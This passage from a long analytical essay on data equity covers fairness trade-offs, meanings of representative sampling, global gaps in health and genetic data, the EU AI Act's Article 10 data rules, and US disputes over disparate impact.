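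Data equity does not settle the conflict between fairness criteria. Even if the registry recorded everyone accurately, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B needed care, the city would still have to choose between equal error rates and flags that mean the same thing in both groups. None of the definitions of data equity specifies which to prefer, but some address who should choose. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, complains that technical teams usually make these choices without democratic input. Under the CDC Foundation's principles, residents would help decide, and group B residents might well accept more unnecessary check-ups in exchange for fewer missed illnesses.

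## How data equity differs from representative data

People can represent others by speaking for them or by being part of a sample. Residents who help choose a fairness criterion speak for neighbours who are not in the room, while an analyst uses the records of people on a health registry to draw conclusions about the whole city. Either kind of representation can exist without the other. A panel with only one member from group B might still argue well for the group, and a registry can include the right share of group B without giving any of them a say.

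### Five meanings of "representative"

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers in 1979 and 1980 on what people mean by a "representative sample". They found that the term had several meanings and that some writers used it as unsupported praise. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call it a "suitcase word", one with many meanings, and also cover its political meaning. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, sort the statistical meanings for people who build datasets.

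Five meanings of "representative" matter most for data equity. Suppose a city wants to survey the health of its one million residents, 1% of whom belong to an ethnic minority.

| Meaning | What the city would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miniature | Interview 5,000 people in the same proportions as the population | Only 50 come from the minority |
| Random sample | Let chance decide whom to interview | Chance could easily supply 36 or 64 from the minority, and some people refuse |
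| Coverage | Make sure that enough people come from every group | Citywide averages are wrong until an analyst corrects them |
| Typical case | Study one neighbourhood that seems average | Anyone unusual disappears |
| Spokespeople | Ask some residents to speak for the others | They may see things differently from the people they speak for |

In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, an early supporter of sampling in official statistics, proposed to the International Statistical Institute that governments could learn about a country from an "approximate miniature" of it, without counting everyone. Chasalow and Levy point out that a perfect miniature is impossible, since it would have to match the population on every trait and every combination of traits. Researchers who tried to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, could do it for only one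 trait at a time, because combining traits such as race and gender left some groups with too few pictures.

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman used the word "representative" to describe the method of sampling instead of the sample. Under the theory that grew from this work, people can have different chances of selection, as long as the statistician knows those chances. A sound method can therefore produce a sample in which one group is heavily overrepresented.

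Choosing typical cases is riskier, because someone has to decide what is typical. For *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 book, Helen and Robert Lynd studied Muncie, Indiana, a city they chose partly to be as representative as possible of American life. They left its Black residents out of their results. One table shows how many schoolchildren agreed that "the white race is the best race on earth", with a note that it includes no answers from Black pupils. Newspapers still presented the book as a picture of the whole country.

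From the 1860s, the US Department of Agriculture collected crop estimates from volunteers who acted as spokespeople for other farmers. It valued them for their good judgement, which made them unlike the average farmer. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, it began asking farmers only about their own farms, and it later moved to random sampling. The figures improved, but farmers lost their long-standing part in producing them, and a historian quoted by Chasalow and Levy concluded that "representativity had replaced participation".

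People who publish datasets today mostly use "representative" to mean coverage of a population's variety. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 140 papers introducing new datasets at two leading AI conferences in 2021. At one conference, 61% of the papers appealed to coverage, 14% appealed to a miniature of the population, and about one in eleven claimed to have representative data without justifying the claim. At the other, 84% appealed to coverage and 31% to a miniature.

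### A group of one in a hundred

The choice between a miniature and coverage has a measurable cost. The usual margin of error for an estimated rate p from n people is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the city interviews 5,000 people in exact proportion, 50 come from the minority and 4,950 from everyone else. Suppose the survey finds that 10% of each group have diabetes. The margin of error is about 8.3 percentage points for the minority and 0.8 for everyone else, so the minority's rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. That range is rough because only five people in the minority sample have the disease. A more careful method gives about 4% to 21%, which is no more useful to a health planner. Yet a sample of 50 would pass the coverage check described earlier, which has a threshold of 30.

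The margin depends on how many people a group supplies, and hardly at all on its share of the population. A proportional survey would need 100,000 interviews to include 1,000 people from the minority. The city could instead keep to 5,000 interviews and deliberately choose more of them from the minority:

| Interviews with the minority | Interviews with everyone else | Margin, minority | Margin, everyone else | Margin, whole city |
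|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,950 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The second plan cuts the minority's margin of error by more than three-quarters and adds only about 0.1 points to the city's. But the minority now makes up 20% of the sample and 1% of the population, so the analyst has to reweight the answers. de Waal and Scholtus (2023) credit the standard solution to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, who gave each person a weight inversely proportional to their chance of inclusion. Here each minority respondent represents 10 residents and each of the others represents 247.5.

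Weights matter most when the groups differ. If 30% of the minority and 10% of everyone else had diabetes, the unweighted sample would contain 700 cases, a rate of 14%. Weighting gives the correct estimate of 10.2%.

When groups differ in size and the budget is limited, a survey cannot both sample each group in proportion to its population and measure every group with equal precision. A city that wants only an overall rate should sample roughly in proportion, but one that wants to know whether a minority group is worse off should sample that group at a higher rate. Under most definitions of data equity, that comparison is important.

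If nobody from a minority group answers a survey, there are no responses to weight. If only the group's English speakers answer, weighting makes them stand for the members who don't speak English, and the estimate is wrong if the two differ.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the same conflict in machine learning, using census survey data on 195,665 employed Californians. They trained models on samples of about 31,000 people to predict income from traits such as age, education and race. One sample was a miniature, matching the full data's mix of age, sex and race. Another favoured people with unusual combinations of traits. Compared with the miniature, the second sample raised the model's overall error by about 5%, but it cut the gap between predictions for white residents and Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data, by about a third.

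Some of that gap may reflect real differences in income, so narrowing it does not prove that the predictions became more accurate for Native Americans. But a measure based on equalized odds, which takes actual income into account, also improved. Another way of choosing a diverse sample reduced accuracy almost not at all but narrowed the prediction gap by only about a tenth. There is a trade-off between accuracy and narrowing the gap, but its size depends heavily on how the researchers pick the sample.

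### Whose health the research describes

The largest gaps in health data are between parts of the world. One is the previously mentioned imbalance in genome-wide association studies, which link genes to diseases and traits. Wang and colleagues measured it using 198,017 records from March 2005 to April 2025 in the GWAS Catalog, a public database of these studies. They merged duplicates within each paper, dropped entries that gave no ancestry, and compared the rest with the world's population.

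| Ancestry | Share of study participants | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European | 87.0% | 9.0% |
| East Asian | 5.1% | 20.0% |
| African | 1.1% | 15.5% |
| South Asian and other Asian | 0.4% | 33.8% |

The participants add up to about 1.83 billion, but they cannot all be different people, because the European share alone would be about 1.6 billion, roughly twice the population of Europe. Merging duplicates within papers does not remove people whose data appear in many papers. The 87.0% is therefore a better measure of how often researchers study people of European ancestry than of how many have given DNA. The 9.0% also looks like Europe's own share of the world's population, so it probably misses many people of European descent in the Americas and Australia. Including them would narrow the gap between the two percentages but not come close to closing it.

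The imbalance does not seem to be shrinking. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that put the European share at 81% in 2016 and 86% in 2021, although those counts may have used different methods. Even the most advanced techniques for applying genetic findings to people of other ancestries do not fully work, so people of African or Asian ancestry benefit less from the research.

Finding variants specific to one ancestry takes a large number of people from that ancestry, whatever its share of the world's population. A genetic dataset that exactly matched the world's population would therefore not be the ideal remedy. It would include nearly four people of South Asian or other Asian ancestry for every European, but, as with the city's 1% minority, it would include too few people from the peoples of Oceania.

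Wang and colleagues also searched Embase, a database of medical literature, for papers from 2014 to 2024 that mentioned electronic health records, and found 37,729 with a geographic label. The US share fell from 48.5% to 39.7% over the decade, but the US and the UK, with 5.1% of the world's people, together still accounted for about half the papers in 2024. Africa, with 18.6% of the world's people, accounted for 2.5%, and South Asia, with 24.2%, for 1.8%.

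This search counted papers, so a study of 500 patients counted as much as one of five million. It is good evidence of where researchers work but weaker evidence of how many patients they cover. The gap also has causes that no sampling plan can fix, such as hospitals that adopted electronic records late or could not afford them. Coverage is uneven within rich countries too. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of American studies that trained clinical AI models on patient data. Of those studies, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and none used patients from 34 other states.

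Each of these studies could be representative of its own target population. But even if a Danish study sampled Danes perfectly, a thousand such studies would still leave most of the world unstudied. Chasalow and Levy note that researchers also apply "representative" to whole collections of studies. No single research team can correct a collection, so the responsibility falls more on those who fund research and build the records.

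### More rows from a faulty device

Adding more people to a dataset does not correct errors in how they are measured. Pulse oximeters, for example, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, and researchers have known about this error for more than 30 years.

Suppose 20% of a hospital's Black patients have dangerously low oxygen, and the device misses 12% of those cases and gives no false alarms. On average, the records will show a rate of 17.6%. With 400 patients, the margin of error is about 3.7 points, so the plausible range is 13.9% to 21.3%, which includes the true 20%. With 10,000 patients, the range narrows to 16.9% to 18.3%, which excludes the true rate, so the larger sample makes the analyst more confident of a wrong answer.

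Reweighting would not help either, because the error is in each reading. Taking an accurate measurement, such as a blood test, from the same patients at the same time would help. A modest number of these paired measurements would show how far off the device is for different skin tones.

Representativeness still matters earlier, when the manufacturer tests the oximeter, because the study needs to include people with dark skin. In a November 2023 discussion paper on improving studies of oximeters before they reach the market, the US Food and Drug Administration stressed the need to consider patients' skin pigmentation as well as their self-reported race and ethnicity.

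### What Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires

European law requires representative data for some AI systems. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data used to train, validate and test such a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible, all judged by the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the developer intends the system to be used, and must take account of the place and setting where it will be used.

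This is closer to requiring that data cover the relevant groups than that they match the population's proportions, and the relevant population is the one the system will serve. A genetic test sold only in Denmark would not need data that mirror the world, but it should work for Danish patients of South Asian descent. The Act does not specify how many of these patients the data must include to be "sufficient". Depending on the use, 50 might be enough, or it might take 1,000.

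European standards bodies are supposed to fill that gap with a standard, prEN 18284. *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, describes it as defining metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, among other qualities. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), who led the drafting group, was still asking for outside help with dataset governance in June 2025. Lawmakers complained about late standards when they amended the Act in 2026.

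Article 10 also deals with problems that a representative sample can hide. Developers must:

- consider where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them
- state their assumptions about what the data measure, which ought to catch a device like the oximeter
- look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the police patrol example
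- identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them

Checking for bias often requires information such as race or health, which EU data protection law treats as "special categories" and mostly forbids processing. Article 10 of the EU AI Act originally contained an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the lawmakers' reasons, mentions tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of a service.

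The processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be sufficient. The organisation must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The law permits the newly included organisations to carry out these checks but does not require them to.

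| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias, in its wider form | Since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 10, for listed uses such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

Article 10 does not apply to systems on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

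The wider permission worries some privacy advocates. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, lists sensitive data in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards. According to Mondaq, EU data protection authorities had recommended allowing such processing only where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious". The final text instead sets a perhaps looser limit, restricting the wider permission to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination.

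The safeguards also hinder equity. A company that corrects a bias in 2028 and deletes its data on race cannot easily check in 2030 whether the bias has returned. The ban on passing the data to other parties also seems to make outside audits harder. Davenport's group had decided not to write a standard for the original exception, partly because it was unclear how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

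Article 10 judges data against the system's intended purpose, which leaves another gap. In the registry example, a developer could define the model's purpose as ranking people who are already on the registry. The data would then match the purpose even though 60% of group B is missing. A regulator could challenge such a narrow purpose, but would first have to notice it. Article 10 also doesn't give the people in the data any say over how the data are used or any share in the gains.

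### When equity depends on representative data

Equity requires representative data when someone will use them to describe a whole population, compare groups or decide how to treat people. For these purposes, a useful definition of representative data is that they include enough people from every affected group and that the analyst knows each person's chance of being selected. The data don't have to match the population's proportions, and for small groups matching them is often a mistake.

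Other equitable uses of data do not need a representative sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that a small, unusual set of cases can show that something people thought rare or absent does happen. Doctors at a few hospitals could show that oximeters fail Black patients more often, but they would need a national sample to say how many patients the error harms nationwide.

Epidemiologists disagree about whether studies of causes should use representative samples. Chasalow and Levy quote one who thinks representativeness may be essential for opinion polls or public health but is "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". That view is reasonable where a cause works in much the same way in everyone, but the genetic studies show that assuming this is risky.

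Data equity can also involve collecting data about powerful people or organisations. Chasalow and Levy mention missing statistics on police brutality and "studying up", which means making the powerful the subject of research. The city in an earlier example never built a database of employers who underpay their taxes. Such a database would serve equity without including any benefit claimants.

Some people may be better off left out of a dataset. A 2019 workshop on this problem was titled "Please Don't Include Us". If immigration officers could read the city's health registry, undocumented residents might reasonably stay off it, even if that meant missing the care programme. Adding them would make the registry more representative but could get them deported. The city would do better to close the registry to immigration officers before inviting undocumented residents to join.

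Representative data are never enough for data equity, even where they are necessary. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. They defended this by citing the 1870 census and other figures, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans, as one would expect so soon after slavery. Starting in 1884, activists won laws against the practice in several northern states. They argued that past death rates did not determine future ones, and that equal insurance was "a matter of right" whatever the figures showed. An accurate new survey might have answered the first argument but would have been irrelevant to the second.

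## Which inequities a shared definition should cover

The definitions of data equity compared here overlap, but no two cover the same set of inequities. In the table, "yes" means the inequity is part of the definition or its main principles, and "partly" means the definition covers only some cases or the inequity appears only in the guidance. "Left out" means the definition explicitly excludes the inequity, and a dash means it isn't addressed.

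| Inequity | Jagadish and colleagues (four facets) | World Economic Forum | UN Chief Executives Board | Wang and colleagues | Linnet Taylor's three pillars | CARE principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Missing variables | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Access | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left out | Yes | Yes |
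| Share of value | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Control | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Data workers | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Future generations | – | Partly | – | – | – | Partly |

We All Count has no column in the table because each team that uses its method decides what to include. Some of the gaps in the table exist only because of who was writing and for whom, but others come from real disagreements. Five of those disagreements matter most for a shared definition.

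### Being recorded or being left alone

Most of the definitions treat people's absence from data as a problem to fix. Gillian Diebold of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, argues this at length in *Closing the Data Divide for a More Equitable U.S. Digital Economy* (2022). The "data divide" is the gap between people who have enough good data collected and used about them and people who do not. Diebold points out that it is harder to close than the gap in internet access. A government can supply the same broadband to every household, but one person's medical records cannot stand in for another's.

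The strongest evidence concerns public services. More than 120 million Americans live in counties where the Environmental Protection Agency does not monitor fine-particle pollution, often because the law bases minimum monitoring requirements on population. The census undercounts American Indians and Alaska Natives, which makes it harder for officials to judge how much of a multibillion-dollar broadband fund tribal areas need. Diebold also cites a 2019 study in which women were 73% more likely than men to suffer serious injuries in a car crash, and blames safety tests that require only male dummies in the driver's seat. That explanation is plausible, but the gap could have other causes, such as differences in the cars people drive.

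Diebold would put public services first rather than record everything, and says that equal ownership of fitness trackers might cost more than it is worth. But Diebold calls privacy and surveillance fears "unwarranted" and argues that some minority communities are at greater risk from having too little good data.

Critics of this view point to the history of who recorded whom. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Why Data Science Needs Feminism* (2020), an extract from their book *Data Feminism*, mentions colonial counts of Indigenous populations and slave traders' logs of the people they put aboard ships. In both cases, the record keepers gained power over the people they recorded. A 2021 Hewlett Foundation post, *Data Equity: Six steps beyond data disaggregation*, takes up their phrase "paradox of exposure". The paradox is that appearing in data helps people when someone is trying to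 serve them but threatens them when someone is persecuting them.

Diebold's own examples show that poorer places do not always lack sensors. In Washington, D.C., microphones that alert police to gunshots cover about a quarter of the city, mostly its lower-income neighbourhoods. Chicago had installed 126 sets of environmental sensors by 2020, and they tended to be in the richest and poorest areas, with few in between. A resident of a poor neighbourhood might reasonably want an air monitor on the corner but no microphone, even though the two devices would add equally to the amount of data about the neighbourhood.

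Diebold answers such worries partly with technical methods. Organisations can strip names from records, or train a model across several databases without pooling them. These methods protect individuals fairly well but do less for groups. A lender that never sees a name can still learn that people in one district often fall behind on loans, then charge everyone there more or heavily advertise expensive credit to them.

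The same rent data can help some tenants and hurt others. American credit bureaus often ignore rent, and privacy law prevents the federal housing department from reporting tenants' payments without their consent. The department found in 2020 that "full-file" reporting, which covers both on-time and missed payments, benefits public housing tenants. If 800 of 1,000 tenants always pay on time and 200 sometimes miss a payment, reporting everyone would help most of the 800 and could damage the scores of the 200.

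Asking for consent would not protect tenants who refuse if nearly all of the 800 agreed and nearly all of the 200 refused, because lenders who know that someone is a tenant would treat a missing rent record as a bad sign. To protect those who refuse, a rule would also have to stop lenders from drawing that conclusion.

More evidence would narrow this dispute. Diebold shows who lacks data, but seldom what happened after the data were collected. Researchers could follow communities for several years after collection begins, tracking the services people gain and any rise in police stops, debt collection or evictions. Whatever they found, a shared definition needs to cover unwanted recording as well as missing people. A definition that mentions only missing people would not cover the complaint of the 200 tenants, whose records would be complete and accurate.

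### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

Even writers who favour equity disagree about whether it means equal outcomes. Quintarelli and colleagues say it focuses on "equality of outcome". The practitioner article *What is Data Equity and Why Does it Matter?*, on data.org, follows the Ford Foundation in listing "equality of opportunity" among the aims of equity.

President Trump used the phrase "equality of opportunity" against much of what equity advocates want. In April 2025, three months after revoking President Biden's equity orders, he signed Executive Order 14281, which the Federal Register published as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order targets disparate-impact liability, the legal rule that a policy can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended harm. In *Executive Order 14281*, the law firm Taft gives the example of an employer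 that requires a high school diploma, which may exclude more people from some groups than from others.

According to the full text reprinted by Ballotpedia, American law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". Trump argues that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to balance their workforce by race, and that this is itself discrimination.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 85 jobs, and the employer uses a test that is a good guide to who can do the work. In group A 50 people pass, and in group B 35 do. Group B's pass rate is 70% of group A's, below the 80% long used in federal hiring guidelines as a warning sign. The employer can defend the test by proving that it is related to the job, but that costs money and might fail. It would be cheaper to hire 47 people from group A and 38 from group B, which would put group B's hiring rate just above 80% of group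 A's. Three people from group A who passed would then lose out on jobs to three from group B who failed, solely because of their group.

Trump overstates the law when he calls the presumption against employers "near insurmountable", because a valid test is a defence. Employers still have an incentive to avoid a lawsuit.

Now suppose that all 200 applicants could do the work, but the employer requires a diploma that has nothing to do with it. In group A, 90 people have the diploma, and in group B, 60 do. The employer applies the same rule to everyone, yet turns away 40 capable people from group B and 10 from group A. Comparing the groups exposes the unnecessary rule, and dropping it helps all 50 people without selecting anyone by race. If the law prohibited only intentional discrimination, the rule would probably remain legal.

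Egalitarians have a deeper argument, which applies even to a good test, that one generation's outcomes shape the next generation's opportunities. If group B's lower pass rate comes from worse schools, and those who fail earn less and live near worse schools themselves, then equal treatment in hiring will keep reproducing the gap. A supporter of the order could reply that the three applicants from group A did not create those schools, and that the state should improve the schools instead. I doubt that data could decide between these positions, because they differ about who should bear the burden of an unequal start.

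The two sides agree on some cases. The health-cost software described earlier did not use race, yet it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. Someone who believes only in equal treatment should want that corrected, because the software treated equally ill patients differently.

The order cannot repeal laws that Congress passed, but it tells federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to start removing the rule from their regulations. Several did so in 2026:

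- In June the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- In July the Education Department dropped its own rule, as Ma (2026) reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*.
- In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases, a change that Appel (2026) covered in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. It argued that they exceed its authority and effectively make companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

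The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The order does not direct agencies to stop recording race. Disaggregated data lose one of their legal uses, but investigators still need them to find deliberate discrimination. American schools, for example, suspend and expel Black students at higher rates. Suppose a district with 500 Black and 500 white pupils suspends 60 Black pupils and 30 white pupils. If staff recorded 240 incidents involving Black pupils and 120 involving white pupils, they suspended someone for a quarter of the incidents in each group, which looks like equal treatment. But staff may report Black pupils for behaviour that they overlook in others. To find out, the district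 would need an independent count of incidents, perhaps from trained observers.

A shared definition could require data good enough to reveal differences between groups without declaring every difference unfair. The Biden administration's idea of "equitable data" came close to this. Many people on both sides could accept such a definition, though egalitarians would consider it only a beginning.

### The data alone or the decisions too

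Wang and colleagues warn that data equity does not guarantee equity in what people learn from data or in what they decide. For example, equal numbers of records from two groups may not allow equally good predictions for both. Ponce and colleagues, writing for the Milbank Memorial Fund, also focus on the data, defining data equity as producing and distributing data that are high-quality, inclusive, actionable and accessible. Jagadish and colleagues and the World Economic Forum include outcomes, and *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* goes furthest, calling for an end to entrenched patterns of domination.

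Suppose a state health survey correctly finds 300 children with asthma in one district and 100 in another. The legislature pays for 200 places in a treatment programme and gives each district 100. Every child with asthma in the second district gets a place, but only a third of those in the first do. The survey staff did their work well, but a definition of data equity that included the legislature's decision would count their project as a failure. Since they could do nothing about that decision, they might reasonably stop taking the definition seriously.

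The narrow definition also makes it easier to identify what needs fixing. If data equity covers everything from the questionnaire to the budget, someone who reads that the state "lacks data equity" cannot know whether to rewrite the survey or lobby the legislature.

The case for the broad definition is that nobody can judge data without knowing what they are for. Under a narrow definition, organisations can also stop before examining how the data are used. An audit of the records behind the health-cost software could have found no problem, because the harm came from the choice to predict spending.

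Wang and colleagues do not keep strictly to the narrow version. In the last phase of their audit, they ask researchers to make sure that policies and tools built on their findings spread the benefits fairly. Whether that happens depends on decisions, often ones that researchers do not control.

The narrow definition would cover most of what matters if better data usually led to fairer decisions when nothing else changed. During the pandemic, some American states published COVID-19 figures by race much earlier than others, so researchers could check whether gaps in testing or vaccination closed faster in those states. However, states that published early may also have tried harder to close the gaps. The oximeter readings that delayed treatment suggest that bad data can make decisions worse, but they don't show that better data usually make decisions fairer.

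Jagadish and colleagues take a middle position, in which outcome equity covers the effects of a data system but not every inequality in people's lives. Applied to the asthma example, this gives an odd result. If the legislators used the survey to set the budget, the unequal places would be a failure of data equity, but if they never opened it, the same places would be ordinary bad policy, even though the children would be no better off. I would include outcomes in a shared definition but have organisations report them separately, so that the state could distinguish its sound survey from its unsound spending.

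### Data workers, long-term effects and relationships

The World Economic Forum changed its position most on these three. Its 2023 paper called for just compensation for people who label data but set long-term effects and relationships aside. The formal definition of 2024 names none of the three, but the accompanying framework covers them all. "Relationship" is one of its ten characteristics, one question concerns long-term social and environmental well-being, and the suggested actions include protecting the mental health of people who label harmful material. The framework also recommends a living wage for "community members" who give their time and expertise, a group that may or may not include hired labellers.

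In *Data Feminism for AI* (2024), Klein and D'Ignazio keep their original seven principles, including making labour visible, and propose two more, on environmental impact and consent.

The simplest reason to include data workers is that their judgements become the data. Suppose a firm pays two cents for each picture labelled. To earn $15 an hour, a worker must label 750 pictures, or one every 4.8 seconds. At that speed people will make mistakes, probably more often with unfamiliar faces or places, and the model will learn those mistakes. The council recommends having several people label each item and measuring how far they agree. This would catch careless errors but not a misunderstanding shared by all the labellers.

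The objection to including data labellers' low pay is that labour law already covers it. A firm that underpays its labellers may also underpay its cleaners, and nobody calls that a data problem. A definition that covered every wrong connected with a data company would be hard to apply and might distract from wrongs that no other field addresses. A firm could test part of this by giving some labellers more pay and more time. If their labels were no better for any group, the case for including them would rest only on fairness to the workers, and labour law might be the better tool, at least in countries that enforce it for contract workers.

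People who create data without being hired to do so have a related complaint. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, analysed 73 public deals for machine learning data. They found that most of the value went to companies that aggregate data, while documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. The parties often kept the terms secret, so creators may have received more than the public record shows. Jia and colleagues add that creators who gain nothing may eventually stop producing the new material that models depend on.

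A definition of data equity should include a long-term effect only if the harm happens through the data. It should include the effects of DNA databases on donors' descendants, for example. Someone who gives a DNA sample to a research database also reveals about half of the DNA of any child they later have, and the child cannot be asked for consent. If the database keeps the sample for eighty years, most of the people it affects may not have been born when the donor signed the form. A data centre's use of electricity and water also affects future generations, but in the same way as a steel mill's, so environmental rules are a better place to address it.

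Relationships between researchers and communities are easy to miss because they do not show up in any single dataset. Suppose a university surveys the same village five times in ten years. Each survey has an ethics committee's approval and a representative sample, but the researchers never report their findings to the village. A reviewer who looked at each survey separately would approve all five, yet the villagers would have good reason to refuse a sixth. Under the CARE principles, the university would have to build a lasting relationship and help the village develop its own skills. A shared definition could cover this with little extra work by including what earlier researchers took from a community and what they gave back.

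### One definition or many

The World Economic Forum argues that the lack of a common definition slows progress, hinders international cooperation and may worsen inequities. Some people in the UN's discussions on data governance have made similar points. According to UNCTAD, at the first meeting of the working group on the subject, in May 2025, Alejandro Saucedo listed a shared taxonomy among six technical foundations that any recommendations would need to be coherent. Linnet Taylor, the data justice scholar, wanted a chapter of the group's report to cover who owns data and who benefits from them. A session at a UN technology forum that year called for less fragmentation in data governance, according to the outcome document published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

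There is good evidence that inconsistent terms do damage. Diebold notes that American federal agencies use 23 terms for sexual violence, so an act counted as "rape" in one survey may be counted as a "nonconsensual sexual act" in another. Anyone trying to learn which groups are most at risk has to guess which figures are comparable. During the pandemic, some states combined Pacific Islanders and Asian Americans in one category, which the federal government had abandoned more than two decades earlier.

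These arguments support agreeing on what a column in a table means, but the Forum's claim is about agreeing on what is fair. Two countries could use the same categories for race and still disagree about whether a village should be able to veto a study of its medical records.

Common standards can also be hard to adopt. In 2021 the FBI moved American police forces to a single new system for reporting crime, which required retraining nearly all the staff involved. About 7,300 of the 18,800 forces (39%), including those of New York and Los Angeles, sent no crime data to the national system that year. The new system may eventually produce better figures, but for a while the national data were less complete than before. Small organisations, including the community groups that data equity is supposed to help, would find such a change hardest to make.

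More basically, advocates of local definitions argue that people should decide for themselves what counts as fair to them. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for software developers, describes data justice as "contextually determined" and offers its six pillars as prompts for reflection rather than as a definition. But a local definition depends on who writes it. A city council that has long neglected one district could leave out whatever that district complains about, and residents would then want an outside standard to cite.

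The Forum's position is less strict than its argument for a common definition suggests, because it also says that its framework is not a "one-size-fits-all" solution. In practice it wants everyone to ask the same questions but allows the answers to vary locally. Researchers could test whether common questions help, though none of the writers discussed here seems to have done so. They could give 40 reviewers the same ten projects to assess, with half using a shared definition and half using their own. If the first group's verdicts agreed more closely, the shared definition would at least have reduced confusion. The researchers would also have to ask the people described in the data what they mind, since reviewers could agree and still be wrong about that.

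A modest shared definition would list the inequities in the table and add unwanted recording and one-sided relationships. It would also require anyone who claims to have achieved data equity to state which of these they checked, who set the standard and who could object. The state in the asthma example could then truthfully claim to have dealt with missing groups, and the parents in the first district could point to the entry on outcomes.
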